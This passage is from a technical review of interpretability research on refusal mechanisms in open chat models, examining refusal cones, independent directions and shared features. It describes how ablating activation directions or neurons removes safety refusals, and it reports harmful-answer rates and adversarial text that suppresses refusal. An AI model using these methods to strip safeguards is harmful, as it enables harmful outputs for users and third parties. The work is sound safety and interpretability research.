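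The cone contains infinitely many directions, so at each training step the researchers sampled some at random and averaged the three losses over them. Training only the basis directions would not have ensured that mixtures of them worked. The researchers sampled evenly across the cone because averaging the basis directions with random weights and rescaling the result would have favored directions near the edges. They also computed the losses on the basis directions themselves, which form the edges of the cone and tend to stop working first.

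They tested a finished cone by ablating 256 random directions from it, one at a time, and measuring how often the model then gave harmful answers. They report cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, but the weakest directions became much weaker as the dimension grew. The drop was marked at five dimensions in Gemma 2 2B, which the researchers suggest does not support a cone that large. The dimension assigned to a model's cone therefore depends on how weak a direction an experimenter is willing to count.

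Larger models seem to have room for larger cones. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the weakest directions deteriorated faster in the smaller models as the cone's dimension increased. Wollschläger and colleagues suggest that this is because larger models have a wider residual stream, with 5,120 entries in the 14B model and 1,536 in the 1.5B model. Width may help, but it can't be a strict limit, because 1,536 dimensions already leave room for far more than five directions at right angles.

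Causing refusals was easier than stopping them. When the researchers added directions from the Qwen cones to harmless requests, nearly all of them induced refusal, even in cones where ablating the weaker directions did little. So whether a direction counts as part of a large cone can depend on whether it is tested by addition or ablation.

They also tested whether different directions in a cone work on different requests. For each harmful request, they tried several directions from Gemma 2 2B's four-dimensional cone and kept the most successful result. They compared this with using one direction and generating the same number of answers with some randomness in word choice. Varying the direction worked better with only a few attempts, but with many attempts the randomness mattered more than the choice of direction. The advantage with few attempts suggests that the directions are not interchangeable,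 although this test used only one small model.

A single mechanism can produce a whole cone, so a cone does not show that a model has several mechanisms for refusing. In the toy model, refusal depends only on whether $a + b$ passes a threshold, and $a + b$ is, up to a constant factor, the component along the direction $(1, 1)$. Yet every non-negative mixture of the two basis directions stops refusals when removed and causes them when added in a large enough amount.

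The toy model also reproduces the weakening at higher dimensions. Suppose $N$ equal signals share the total of 6. Removing one leaves $6 - 6/N$, which is 3 with two signals, 4 with three and 4.8 with five. With seven signals it would be 5.14, which is above the threshold, so the model would still refuse. Real models are far messier, but the example shows that the cones, which rule out a unique refusal direction, are compatible with a single process that reads many directions at once.

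### Orthogonal directions can still interact

Whether two refusal directions belong to different mechanisms is a question about what the model does with them, and the angle between them does not answer it. At the moment of ablation, right angles do guarantee separation. If $r$ and $v$ are at right angles and both have length one, then removing $v$ from an activation $h$ leaves its component along $r$ unchanged:

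$$r^\top (h - v v^\top h) = r^\top h$$

But later layers read the altered activation and may add a different amount along $r$. Suppose $v = (1, 0)$, $r = (0, 1)$ and the activation is $(4, 1)$. If the next module adds half of the first entry to the second, the result is $(4, 3)$. If an experimenter ablates $v$ first, the module receives $(0, 1)$ and adds nothing. The component along $r$ then ends at 1 instead of 3, although the ablation itself did not change it.

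Wollschläger and colleagues found this effect in real models. They searched for a refusal direction at right angles to the difference-in-means direction, then ablated each of the two and tracked the other through the layers on 128 harmful requests. Ablating either one weakened the other in the later layers, so the right angle between them was not enough to count them as separate directions.

They therefore introduced a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions are representationally independent if ablating either one leaves the other as strongly expressed as before, at every layer:

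$$\cos(h_\ell, r) = \cos(h_\ell^{\,v\text{ ablated}}, r) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos(h_\ell, v) = \cos(h_\ell^{\,r\text{ ablated}}, v)$$

Here $\cos$ is cosine similarity, the component of an activation along a direction divided by the activation's length. The criterion covers indirect effects because it compares activations at each layer after all earlier layers have run with the ablation in place. Ablation can raise the cosine without changing the component, because it shortens the activation. This should matter little in a stream with thousands of dimensions, unless the ablated direction makes up a large part of the activation.

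To find independent directions, the researchers added a fourth loss that penalizes any change in these cosines. They applied it only to the first 90% of the layers, because close to the output it constrained the model's answers too much. That makes sense, since if two directions both change whether the model refuses, their effects must converge somewhere before the first word of the reply. Because the loss doesn't cover the last tenth of the layers, the directions can still influence each other there.

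In each model, Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction independent of the difference-in-means direction, then another independent of both, and continued until they had five. Ablating these directions one at a time produced harmful answers much more often than ablating random directions did. But each new direction tended to be weaker than the last. The researchers suggest this may be because each search has to satisfy more constraints than the one before, or because the models contain only a limited number of directions that contribute independently.

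In Gemma 2 2B they also removed several independent directions together. The rate of harmful answers rose with each added direction, and with four or more it exceeded the rate from ablating the difference-in-means direction, though gains beyond four were small. Removing several difference-in-means directions taken from different layers did no better than removing one, so the independent directions probably capture different parts of what produces a refusal.

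This result is the hardest in the paper to reconcile with a strict one-direction view. By construction, ablating any one of the independent directions leaves the difference-in-means direction almost as strongly expressed as before. If ablating four of them together stops most refusals, the model often answers even though the difference-in-means direction may still be expressed. A defender of the one-direction view could object that the researchers enforced independence only in pairs, so ablating four together might still weaken that direction. Settling this would require measuring how strongly it is expressed during the joint ablation.

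Wollschläger and colleagues found refusal cones and representationally independent directions in separate searches. The basis directions of a cone are at right angles to each other, with no constraint on how they interact in later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues do not claim that mixtures of the independent directions control refusal. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* conflates the two results when it describes the cones as made of representationally independent directions.

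### What a successful ablation implies

The toy model helps explain how one ablation can stop refusals when several signals contribute to them. The two signals are still $a = b = 3$ for a harmful request and $a = b = 1$ for a harmless one. Under one possible rule, the model refuses when $a + b$ exceeds 5. Under another, it refuses when either signal exceeds 2.

| Intervention | Refuses if $a + b > 5$ | Refuses if $a > 2$ or $b > 2$ |
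|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, no change | Yes (6) | Yes |
| Harmful request, $a$ removed | No (3) | Yes, because $b = 3$ |
| Harmful request, $b$ removed | No (3) | Yes, because $a = 3$ |
| Harmful request, both removed | No (0) | No |
| Harmless request, 4 added to $a$ | Yes (6) | Yes |

Under the first rule, removing $a$ stops refusal and adding to $a$ causes it, so $a$ is both necessary and sufficient by the tests in Arditi and colleagues' paper. But $a$ carries only half the signal, and $b$ would pass the same tests. A successful ablation therefore shows that the model could not reach its threshold without the direction, but not that the direction held the whole signal.

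Under the second rule, $b$ is a backup, so removing $a$ alone changes nothing even though the model uses it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes the same problem with logic gates. Disrupting one input at a time has an effect if a component needs both inputs (an "and"), but not if either input is enough (an "or"). Restoring one input at a time in a disrupted model does the reverse, revealing the inputs of an "or" but not those of an "and".

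In Gemma 2 2B, removing one independent direction stops some refusals, and removing more stops more. This suggests that many contributions add up toward a refusal threshold, which different requests clear by different margins. If each direction had been a complete backup for the others, removing one would have done almost nothing.

This also weakens the inference from independent directions to independent mechanisms. In the toy model, $a$ and $b$ are perfectly independent in Wollschläger and colleagues' sense, since removing one leaves the other at 3. Under the first rule, both still contribute to a single decision. Representational independence means that two signals do not depend on each other, but a later part of the model may still combine them.

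### Whether the model uses these directions

Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that optimizing all their directions on the same target responses may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. Those responses came from the difference-in-means direction, so the researchers were in effect searching for other ways to reproduce what that direction does. Such a search could easily miss a mechanism that produces a different sort of refusal, such as changing the subject. They also say that they cannot rule out other regions of activation space that control refusal.

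The other, more basic objection is that gradient descent looks for any direction that produces the required outputs, so it may find one that the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can happen with a combination of two unrelated directions. Activation along the first differs between two kinds of prompt, but no later part of the model uses it. Activation along the second can change the output, but does not normally differ between the prompts. An intervention on the combination can transfer the difference from the first direction to the second.

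Their examples come from activation patching, but the arithmetic is much the same for ablation. Let the first entry of an activation be the one that the rest of the model doesn't use and the second be the dormant one. Harmful requests give $(4, 0)$ and harmless ones $(0, 0)$. Ablating the direction $(1, 1)$, scaled to length one, turns $(4, 0)$ into $(2, -2)$. The dormant entry is now $-2$, a value it never has in normal use. This change could stop the model from refusing.

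Such a direction could satisfy all three losses. Removing it from a harmful request changes the answer, and adding it to a harmless one pushes the dormant entry the other way. Removing it from the harmless activation $(0, 0)$ changes nothing, so the retain loss does not protect against this problem. However, Makelov and colleagues argue that interventions in the residual stream, where Wollschläger and colleagues intervened, are less prone to it. Makelov and colleagues' cases arise inside MLP layers, whose output matrices map many directions to zero.

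A strong effect does not rule out the objection either. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compared learned directions with copying a model's whole internal state from one input to another. Copying the whole state involves no training, so it transfers only what the network itself produces. When Qwen 2.5 0.5B read movie reviews, copying only the part of the state along one learned direction, just before the output, moved the answer three times as far as copying the whole state. Changing only the training objective, so that it targeted the network's own effect instead of rewarding a larger one, removed most of the excess.

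They studied patching rather than refusal. But Wollschläger and colleagues also trained their directions to make chosen responses as likely as possible, so a high success rate partly results from that training. The direction that stops the most refusals may therefore not be the closest to the model's own mechanism.

Wollschläger and colleagues addressed the concern that no input might ever activate the directions they found. They showed that adding text alone to a harmful request can greatly reduce how strongly the first independent direction appears in the model's activations. With the added text, the model complied 36% of the time, about as often as when they ablated that direction.

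This answers part of the objection. The component along the direction varies with what the model reads, and it can be low when the model complies. But the researchers chose the text both to suppress that component and to obtain compliance, so the two may have occurred together without one causing the other. The text may also have changed other refusal signals. A more direct test would take ordinary harmful requests, some refused and some answered, and check whether the component along the independent direction predicts which are refused, after accounting for the original refusal direction.

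### Other evidence for several directions

In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave a Llama 3.1 8B chat model extra safety training on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. They then examined how the model's activations had shifted. The shift had one dominant direction, which predicted whether the model refused. Removing that direction eliminated the refusals that the extra training had taught.

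The smaller directions, all at right angles to the dominant one, responded to features of the prompt other than harm. One responded to words that set up a fictional or hypothetical scene, and it worked against the dominant direction. Another responded to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-playing jailbreaks, and it strengthened the dominant direction. When Pan and colleagues removed one small direction, the model stopped refusing one type of jailbreak but still refused the others.

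The smaller directions mostly act by raising or lowering the dominant one, so the directions are not equal and independent. There are many inputs but something close to a single output, which fits the toy model's first rule well. Pan and colleagues also found signs that the usual refusal direction is an aggregate of several safety features, which may explain why difference-in-means is so effective. But their method can detect only what the extra training changed, so it would miss any mechanism the model already had.

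In *SOM Directions are Better than One*, Piras, Mura and colleagues (2025) compared removing one direction with removing two to seven. Removing several directions produced more harmful answers on HarmBench in all eight models they tested. The table gives the rates for five of those models, along with the rate for a single direction found by Wollschläger and colleagues' method.

| Model | Difference-in-means | One optimized direction | Several directions |
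|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 1.3% | 59.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.1% | 32.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.9% | 91.8% | 96.3% |
| Qwen 7B | 81.1% | 83.0% | 88.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 88.1% | 89.3% | 93.7% |

The gain from removing several directions instead of one varies widely between models. In the two Qwen models, removing one direction already produced most of the effect. In Gemma 2 9B, the difference-in-means direction did poorly, but a single optimized direction nearly matched several, so the problem was mostly the choice of direction, not the number. Only the Llama models show a large gain that a better single direction did not provide. The comparison also favors the larger sets, because Piras and colleagues searched for the combination that produced the most harmful answers but searched less thoroughly for the best single difference-in-means direction.

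The Llama 3 8B result is surprisingly low for one direction, since Wollschläger and colleagues scored about 80% with difference-in-means on the same model. The two teams used different prompts and judges, and each computed its own direction from its own data. Because the baseline differs so much between the two studies, the size of the improvement over it is not very reliable as a general figure.

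The Llama 2 result bears on the puzzle of the system prompt. Piras and colleagues ran each model with its default system prompt, and in Llama 2 removing one direction had no effect. They note that they could not reproduce the 22.6% attack success rate reported by Arditi and colleagues. Removing several directions raised the rate to 59.1%. The refusals that remain in Llama 2 after one direction is removed under that prompt therefore depend, at least partly, on directions that can also be removed.

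Piras and colleagues found that their directions were moderately or strongly aligned with one another and with the difference-in-means direction. They take this as evidence against Wollschläger and colleagues' requirement that directions be perpendicular, which may exclude meaningful directions that happen to be similar. The two teams disagree less than it seems, because two similar directions span a plane, and any plane also has a pair of perpendicular axes. Both teams can be right that refusal takes up more than one dimension while disagreeing about which directions within that space are meaningful.

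Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, independently reran the cone search on four Qwen models and found modest gains. Removing five directions instead of one raised the rate of harmful answers by between 3 and 11 percentage points. In Qwen 2.5 7B the rate rose from 67% to 72%, with an uncertainty of about 5 points on each figure. Winninger's own method gained more from extra directions. In Qwen 3 8B, removing the third, fourth and fifth directions it found helped to stop refusals, but adding them barely induced refusal, and the usual test for a refusal direction requires both effects.

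An average over many harmful requests may fit some of them badly. Under the toy model's second rule, either signal is enough for a refusal. The difference between the harmful and harmless means points along $(1, 1)$, and ablating that direction moves the typical harmful request from $(3, 3)$ to $(0, 0)$, so the model answers it. But an unusual request that produces $(6, 1)$ moves to $(2.5, -2.5)$, and the model still refuses it because the first signal is above 2. This could happen even among requests that all ask for something harmful, and it becomes more likely if different kinds of refusal have their own directions, as *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports.

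## What different kinds of refusal share

Nearly all the experiments so far used harmful requests. Chat models also decline requests they cannot carry out, such as transcribing a recording, and requests that are missing something, such as translating a text the user forgot to attach. If a model uses one mechanism to decline all three kinds of request, the refusal direction has little to do with harm specifically. If it uses a separate mechanism for each, removing a direction found with harmful requests should leave the other refusals intact.

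In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues compared different kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Each kind had a different direction, but adding any of these directions had much the same effect. Joad and colleagues explain this by a core of internal features that all kinds of refusal share. There is good evidence that the different kinds share something, but it is much less clear how much, and the main ablation results need correcting before they can help answer that.

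### Eleven sets of prompts

Joad and colleagues put together 11 sets of prompts from four public benchmarks. Six sets cover safety and content policy, with topics such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Two cover requests the model cannot fulfill, either because they involve formats it does not support, such as images, or because they treat it as a person with a body and a past. Two contain requests that are incomplete or have no determinate answer. The last comes from XSTest, a benchmark that mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that resemble them. For each set, they paired 32 prompts that a model should decline with 32 harmless ones and computed a difference-in-means direction from activations near the end of the chat template.

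They describe the typical cosine between two of these directions as 0.4 to 0.6, but their values for Gemma range more widely, and 26 of the 55 pairs are above 0.6.

| Pair of directions in Gemma 2 9B | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Hate speech and help with crimes | 0.92 |
| Unsupported and indeterminate requests | 0.80 |
| Hate speech and unsupported requests | 0.50 |
| General safety and incomplete requests | 0.13 |
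| XSTest and incomplete requests | −0.06 |

The directions fall into two groups, one for safety and content policy and one for impossible or unclear requests. Sampling noise does not explain the differences between directions, because directions from fresh samples of the same category had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.95. Topic does not seem to explain them either. When the researchers labeled the prompts by subject, every set covered many subjects, and politics and law appeared in all 11 sets.

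A cosine of 0.5 may be very weak evidence that two kinds of refusal share a representation. Ten of the 11 sets draw their harmless prompts from the same pool, so their directions start from nearly the same harmless mean. If this mean and the means of two refused sets are all equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle, and the angle between the two directions is 60 degrees, which has a cosine of 0.5. Two kinds of refusal with nothing in common could therefore produce the typical value. The cosine of 0.92 for hate speech and crime is well above this and is better evidence of a shared representation.

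Mistaken refusals of harmless requests give yet another direction. Joad and colleagues subtracted the mean activation for harmless prompts that the model answered from the mean for harmless prompts that it refused. The result had a cosine of only about 0.10 with the usual direction, which contrasts refused harmful prompts with answered harmless ones. Noise does not explain the low cosine, because two independent estimates of the mistaken-refusal direction had a cosine of 0.77 with each other. The two directions should have been much more alike if the usual one mainly represented the decision to refuse, which suggests that much of what difference-in-means picks up is harm.

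### Adding any of the directions

To test what adding a direction does, Joad and colleagues used 100 prompts that a model should decline and 100 harmless ones, chosen so that the unmodified model refused half of each group. When they added any of the 11 directions to Gemma at the strength they report, it refused 92 to 100% of the first group and 93 to 100% of the harmless prompts. Most of the directions did the same in the other two models, but the direction for incomplete requests raised refusals in Llama to only 65% and 70% for the two groups and had no clear effect in Qwen.

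The directions differed more in the style of refusal they produced. When the researchers asked how to steal money from an old lady while adding the direction for questions that treat the model as a person, the model replied that it was an AI and could not steal. With the direction for incomplete requests, it said it did not understand and asked for more context. A second model sorted the steered replies to 25 harmful prompts per direction by the reason given. The table shows the most common reason for each direction and how often it occurred.

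| Direction added | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the model as a person | Inability (100%) | Harm (48%) | Harm (64%) |
| Unsupported request | Inability (100%) | Unclear request (40%) | Inability (84%) |
| Incomplete request | Unclear request (76%) | Unclear request (60%) | No refusal (60%) |
| Hate speech | Harm (72%) | Harm (88%) | Harm (100%) |

Even without steering, one would expect the models to cite harm when refusing these prompts, so the first three rows are the informative ones. In those rows, steering has a strong effect on refusal style in Gemma and a less consistent effect in the other models.

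Joad and colleagues tested whether this style comes from the kind of refusal or from the topic by rewriting the prompts behind a direction to keep their topic but invite a different kind of refusal. When they turned safety prompts into requests for something the model cannot do, steering raised the number of Gemma's replies that cited inability from 6 to 26 out of 50. The other five rewrites changed the count by at most seven replies.

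Joad and colleagues compare the 11 directions to a single control knob. The comparison fits best at high strength, where the model refuses nearly everything and any differences between the directions are hidden. At 60% of the reported strength, the safety and policy directions, including the XSTest one, made Gemma refuse 96 to 100% of harmless prompts, while the other four made it refuse only 47 to 71%.

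Some simple geometry explains why directions that do equally well when added can differ greatly when removed. Suppose the later layers read refusal from a single direction $v$, and an experimenter has an estimate $\hat r$ whose cosine with $v$ is $c$. Adding $\alpha \hat r$ raises the component along $v$ by $\alpha c$. Ablating $\hat r$ from a signal of size $s$ along $v$ leaves

$$s(1 - c^2)$$

With $c = 0.5$, addition has half the effect it would have with a perfect estimate, but doubling $\alpha$ makes up for that. Ablation leaves 75% of the signal and has no strength parameter to increase. Even with $c = 0.9$, it leaves 19%. So a single mechanism and 11 imperfect estimates of its direction would be enough to make addition look uniform and ablation look erratic.

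### Removing the directions

Joad and colleagues report two ablation tests with seemingly contradictory results. In one, they removed a direction derived from safety prompts and tested each model on 47 prompts per set that Gemma had originally refused. Gemma no longer refused any of the requests for hate speech, criminal help or inappropriate content, and it refused 4 to 15% of those in the other safety and policy sets. In the other test, they ablated the direction from each set in turn and counted how many refusals this removed in a common pool of prompts. Ablating the direction from the general safety set, drawn from the WildGuardMix dataset, removed only 12.5% of refusals in Qwen, 14.1% in Llama and 1.8% in Gemma.

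These cannot be the same safety direction. The different test prompts do not explain the gap, because removing the second direction eliminated only 2.5% of Gemma's refusals even on safety and policy prompts. Joad and colleagues do not specify which prompts the first direction came from. The most likely candidate is one they call Curated-32, which also comes from 32 refused and 32 answered WildGuardMix prompts, but ones selected using the dataset's own refusal labels. Removing it eliminated 95.7% of Gemma's refusals on safety and policy prompts. The match is not exact, because removing Curated-32 eliminated only 25% of Gemma's other refusals, while removing the first direction eliminated more than half.

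The second correction is to the headline result. Joad and colleagues report that a direction built from a mixture of all 11 sets removed 87.1% of refusals in Qwen, 69.5% in Llama and 81.1% in Gemma, and they take this as evidence of a shared core. But according to their appendix, none of these figures came from the plain mixture, which removed far fewer refusals. The Qwen figure came from Curated-32, which uses only WildGuardMix. The Llama and Gemma figures came from a filtered mixture that keeps only short questions the model refuses bluntly, and both are the best of five random draws.

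| Source of the direction | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety set | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Plain mixture, average of five draws | 35.0% | 37.9% | 45.8% |
| Plain mixture, best draw | 63.8% | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| Filtered mixture, average of five draws | 51.4% | 65.5% | 78.9% |
| Curated-32 | 87.1% | 60.5% | 75.8% |

The Llama column is the least reliable because the prompts were ones that a Qwen model had refused, and Llama may have answered some of them without ablation.

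The corrected results still show that one direction can remove most refusals in a mixed pool, but they don't show that mixing kinds of refusal makes a direction work. Curated-32 and the general safety set are the same size and come from the same dataset, yet the direction from one removed 75.8% of Gemma's refusals and the direction from the other removed 1.8%. In Qwen, the direction from XSTest alone removed 73.5% of refusals according to the main results and 91.8% according to the appendix, so a single set can be enough. The choice of prompts clearly matters a lot, in ways the categories don't capture. If ablation barely works, the researcher may only have a poor estimate of a direction that would work.

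The clearest sign of separate mechanisms is that, in the first test, Gemma still declined 34 to 45% of the impossible, incomplete and indeterminate requests after the safety direction was removed. Joad and colleagues attribute these remaining refusals to components outside that direction. But more than half of the refusals stopped, even though the requests had little to do with safety, which is good evidence that the different kinds of refusal share a component.

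The refusals that remain after ablation are hard to interpret, because a model without any refusal mechanism would still decline many of these requests. A text model can't play a song or translate text it hasn't been given. Joad and colleagues detect refusals with WildGuard, whose labels matched those of human annotators on 96.3% of the replies on which the annotators agreed with each other. But when a reply asked what kind of food a friend liked before recommending a restaurant, WildGuard counted that as a refusal too. Some of the remaining refusals are probably sensible replies like these.

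### Shared and specialized features

To find out what the directions have in common, Joad and colleagues broke them down with a sparse autoencoder. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) gives the usual motivation for this tool: a network seems to represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions, a hypothesis known as superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that takes an activation $x$ and rewrites it as a sum of directions $d_j$ from a large dictionary, each multiplied by a non-negative number $z_j$:

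$$\hat x = \sum_j z_j d_j$$

The sparse autoencoder is trained to keep $\hat x$ close to $x$ and nearly all the $z_j$ at zero. Each dictionary entry is a feature, which is active on a token when its $z_j$ is above zero. Researchers guess what a feature represents by looking at the texts that activate it most.

Two directions can have a moderate cosine and still consist of exactly the same features. For example, if two features are at right angles, a direction that weights them 3 to 1 and another that weights them 1 to 3 have a cosine of 0.6, because $(3, 1) \cdot (1, 3) = 6$ and each vector's squared length is 10. Joad and colleagues explain why distinct refusal directions have a common effect by proposing that different kinds of refusal use largely the same features in different proportions.

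For each set, they ranked Gemma's features by how much more often each was active on refused prompts than on answered ones, at the last token before the reply. Steering with the average of the top ten made both Gemma and Llama refuse more, and random features had much less effect. They then compared the top 1,000 of the 16,384 features in each layer across the 11 sets. Some pairs of lists shared only 787, 767 and 731 features in the three layers, so no more than that can appear in all 11 lists. The reported figures of 878 to 893, depending on the layer, therefore cannot be right. The overlap is still very large, since two lists of this length would share only about 60 features by chance.

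Part of the overlap may come from the length of the lists. A sparse autoencoder typically activates a few dozen features per token, so a list of 1,000 probably includes many that barely distinguish refused prompts from answered ones. These weak features could be the same in every set without having anything to do with refusal.

The rest of the features appear in only one or a few lists. Some respond to requests for instructions on committing crimes, and others to requests for drawings or audio transcription. Joad and colleagues suggest that these specialized features account for the different styles of refusal.

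The feature labels are less reliable than the overlaps. GPT-4 described one shared feature as responding to missing input when shown prompts from all the sets, but to malware requests when shown only prompts about crime. Joad and colleagues take this to mean that the feature depends on context. A simpler possibility is that the feature activates when the model is about to refuse for any reason, and that GPT-4 described whichever refused prompts it was given.

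### Features that stay dormant

Checking which features are active on a refused prompt misses any that become active only after an ablation. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, found signs of such features in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. For each of 861 harmful prompts, they tried to prune the features closest to the model's refusal direction to a smaller set whose removal still made the model comply. They succeeded on 70% of the prompts in Llama and 33% in Gemma. Removing the same number of random active features almost never made the model comply.

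Across all the prompts, the search found 110 features in Llama and 2,538 in Gemma. To the researchers' surprise, 77 of Llama's features and 1,656 of Gemma's were inactive on prompts where removing them had seemed necessary. Setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing by itself. But when the researchers removed only the active features, the number of prompts on which they succeeded fell from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma. Prakash and colleagues conclude that removing the active features lets the inactive ones switch on and restore the refusal. Other researchers have called this kind of self-repair the hydra effect.

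The location of the reactivated features makes it doubtful that they are a backup for recognizing harmful requests. In Llama, 74% of them switched on at special tokens, and nearly all of those at the marker that opens every text. This marker comes before the request, and attention at each token can use only that token and earlier ones, so activity there cannot be a response to the request. It may be a side effect of the ablation that then disturbs the processing of later tokens.

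There is some evidence that these features affect refusal anyway. When Prakash and colleagues forced them on at the first token, Gemma described meditation as potentially harmful, and at higher values it refused to discuss it. Llama only produced broken sentences containing the word "no".

If the dormant features are real backups, the refusal that remains after ablation may come from a part of the model that contributed nothing before. Joad and colleagues' explanation instead assumes that the other components were already contributing. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by comparing which features are active on the same prompt before and after ablation. Prakash and colleagues removed sets of features rather than one direction, so their result does not show whether ordinary abliteration also activates dormant features.

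Individual features are also an unstable basis for such claims. Prakash and colleagues cite a finding that autoencoders trained from different random starting points share only about 30% of their features. Most of the features they identified as critical had descriptions about punctuation and programming. When they assigned Llama's features to categories of harm based on which prompts activated them, human annotators agreed with the assignments only 13.42% of the time.

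### Refusals that change only their wording

Residual refusal can also be hard to recognize. Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, looked for individual neurons in the MLP modules that control refusal. They gave each neuron a score

$$I_n = c_n \, \Delta a_n$$

where $c_n$ measures how strongly the neuron pushes the first word of the reply toward refusal and away from agreement, and $\Delta a_n$ is how much its activation changes when the researchers scramble the spelling of key words in a harmful request. In Qwen3 4B, they selected the 50 highest-scoring neurons out of 350,208. Disabling these reduced the model's preference for refusal words by 64% on the prompts used to find them. Disabling 50 random neurons in the same layers had almost no effect.

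They then ran the edited model on 520 harmful prompts. In 57% of cases, the model replaced its stock refusal with a warning that the act was illegal or unethical, and gave no help in carrying it out. Another 18% of replies were unclear, and some of these began writing the requested story or article before changing course. Only three replies complied, all with disclaimers. Liu and colleagues conclude that the 50 neurons control superficial refusal phrases and not the model's more robust tendency to warn about harm, which survived the removal of 500 neurons.

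In a smaller test in the same paper, 12 of 14 refusals were counted as flipping to compliance after 50 neurons were removed. This is most plausibly because the test allowed only two outcomes, so a warning without a refusal phrase counted as compliance. If so, the same edit can look like an almost complete success or an almost complete failure, depending on the measure.

When measuring residual refusal, a count of stock phrases can therefore reach zero while the model still declines most harmful requests. Liu and colleagues' result doesn't imply that ablating a direction has the same limited effect, since a moderation model classified many answers in Arditi and colleagues' experiments as unsafe. The result also varies by model, as disabling the selected neurons had no effect in Gemma 2 or Gemma 4.

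### How far a shared core reconciles the two views

A shared core explains the main observations on both sides fairly well. If many signals feed a common set of features, many directions can induce refusal, and removing a single well-chosen one can stop most of it. This is close to the toy rule in which a model refuses once several signals together pass a threshold. On this reading, the direction Arditi and colleagues found is one effective mixture of the shared features, and the many directions found later are other mixtures.

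Shared features explain Wollschläger and colleagues' independent directions less well. If two directions consisted of the same features, removing one should usually weaken the other, but they found pairs in which removing one left the other almost unchanged through most of the layers. Joad and colleagues measured angles and shared features but did not test how ablating one of their directions affects another, so we can't yet tell whether their 11 directions belong to one mechanism or to several that converge late.

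Joad and colleagues looked for shared features only at the last token before the reply, so the different kinds of refusal could plausibly converge only late. By that point the model is about to write similar opening words, whatever the reason for the refusal. The shared core may largely be the mechanism for starting a refusal, while separate, earlier processes recognize danger, impossibility and missing information. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence of this for danger in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, where they found that features for harm are distinct from the refusal features they influence.

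## The view that recognizing harm is separate from refusing

If the features that all refusals share only start the reply, the model must recognize danger somewhere else. Zhao and colleagues found that refusal weakens without the template tokens. They propose that a chat model encodes whether a request is harmful mainly at the instruction token, and determines whether to refuse mainly at the post-instruction token. If so, the refusal direction belongs to the second stage, and a model without it would still recognize harmful requests but answer them.

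Many researchers had assumed that the refusal direction represents harm, because they computed it from harmful and harmless prompts. Zhao and colleagues cite Yu and colleagues (2025), who interpreted ablation as making a model perceive harmful requests as less harmful.

There is good evidence that models represent harm and refusal differently. It is less certain that they still recognize harm after ablation, because the main experiments used steering and fine-tuning instead.

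### Requests where harm and refusal come apart

Harm and refusal coincide on most prompts, so Zhao and colleagues studied the exceptions, which are harmful requests that models answer and harmless ones they refuse. For example, Llama 3 declined to explain how to "strangle options", a trading strategy, apparently because of the verb.

The researchers collected such prompts for Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They also averaged the activations of ordinary cases into two reference points, one for harmful requests that the model refused and one for harmless requests that it answered. They then scored each mismatched prompt by which reference point its activation $h$ was closer to:

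$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{answered harmless}})$$

A harmful request that the model answered shares its harmfulness with the first group and its outcome with the second. The sign of the score therefore indicates whether harmfulness or outcome matters more at a given token. Zhao and colleagues computed the score at every layer, with separate reference points for each token.

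| Mismatched request | At the instruction token | At the post-instruction token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Closer to refused harmful | Closer to answered harmless |
| Harmless but refused | Closer to answered harmless | Closer to refused harmful |

In all three models, the mismatched prompts on average grouped by harmfulness at the instruction token and by outcome (refused or answered) at the post-instruction token. The grouping by outcome appeared in early layers in Llama 3 and Qwen2, but only in later layers in Llama 2. The researchers also tested neighboring tokens, but the instruction token was the only one where both kinds of mismatched prompt grouped by harmfulness in every model.

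The reversal between the two tokens makes this evidence persuasive. The choice of datasets might explain the grouping at one token, because the harmless reference group included XSTest prompts that the model had answered, and these resemble the XSTest prompts that it refused. But the prompts are the same at both tokens, so the datasets could explain the reversal only if their effect flipped within a few template tokens.

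Individual requests varied around the averages. In Llama 2, many of the harmful requests that the model answered still scored as harmful at the instruction token, but not all did. The model may have answered some requests because it failed to recognize the harm.

Joad and colleagues' direction for mistaken refusals is harder to reconcile with this view. It barely resembled the usual refusal direction, even though they measured both near the end of the chat template. In activation space, a mistaken refusal can be closer to an ordinary refusal than to an answer and still lack much of what a harmful request adds, so the post-instruction token probably carries information about harm as well as refusal.

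### The harmfulness direction

Zhao and colleagues define the harmfulness direction as a difference-in-means at the instruction token:

$$v_{\text{harm}} = \mu^{\text{inst}}_{\text{harmful}} - \mu^{\text{inst}}_{\text{harmless}}$$

The researchers computed the refusal direction the same way as the harmfulness direction, but at the post-instruction token and from refused and answered requests. Both directions came from much the same prompts, because the model refused nearly all the harmful requests and answered the harmless ones. The two directions therefore differ chiefly in the token at which the researchers measured them.

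Adding either direction can make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals 94% of the time at its best layer, and the refusal direction 100%. In Llama 2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction was much less effective than the refusal direction. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a harm signal contributes to refusal but is not always enough to cause it.

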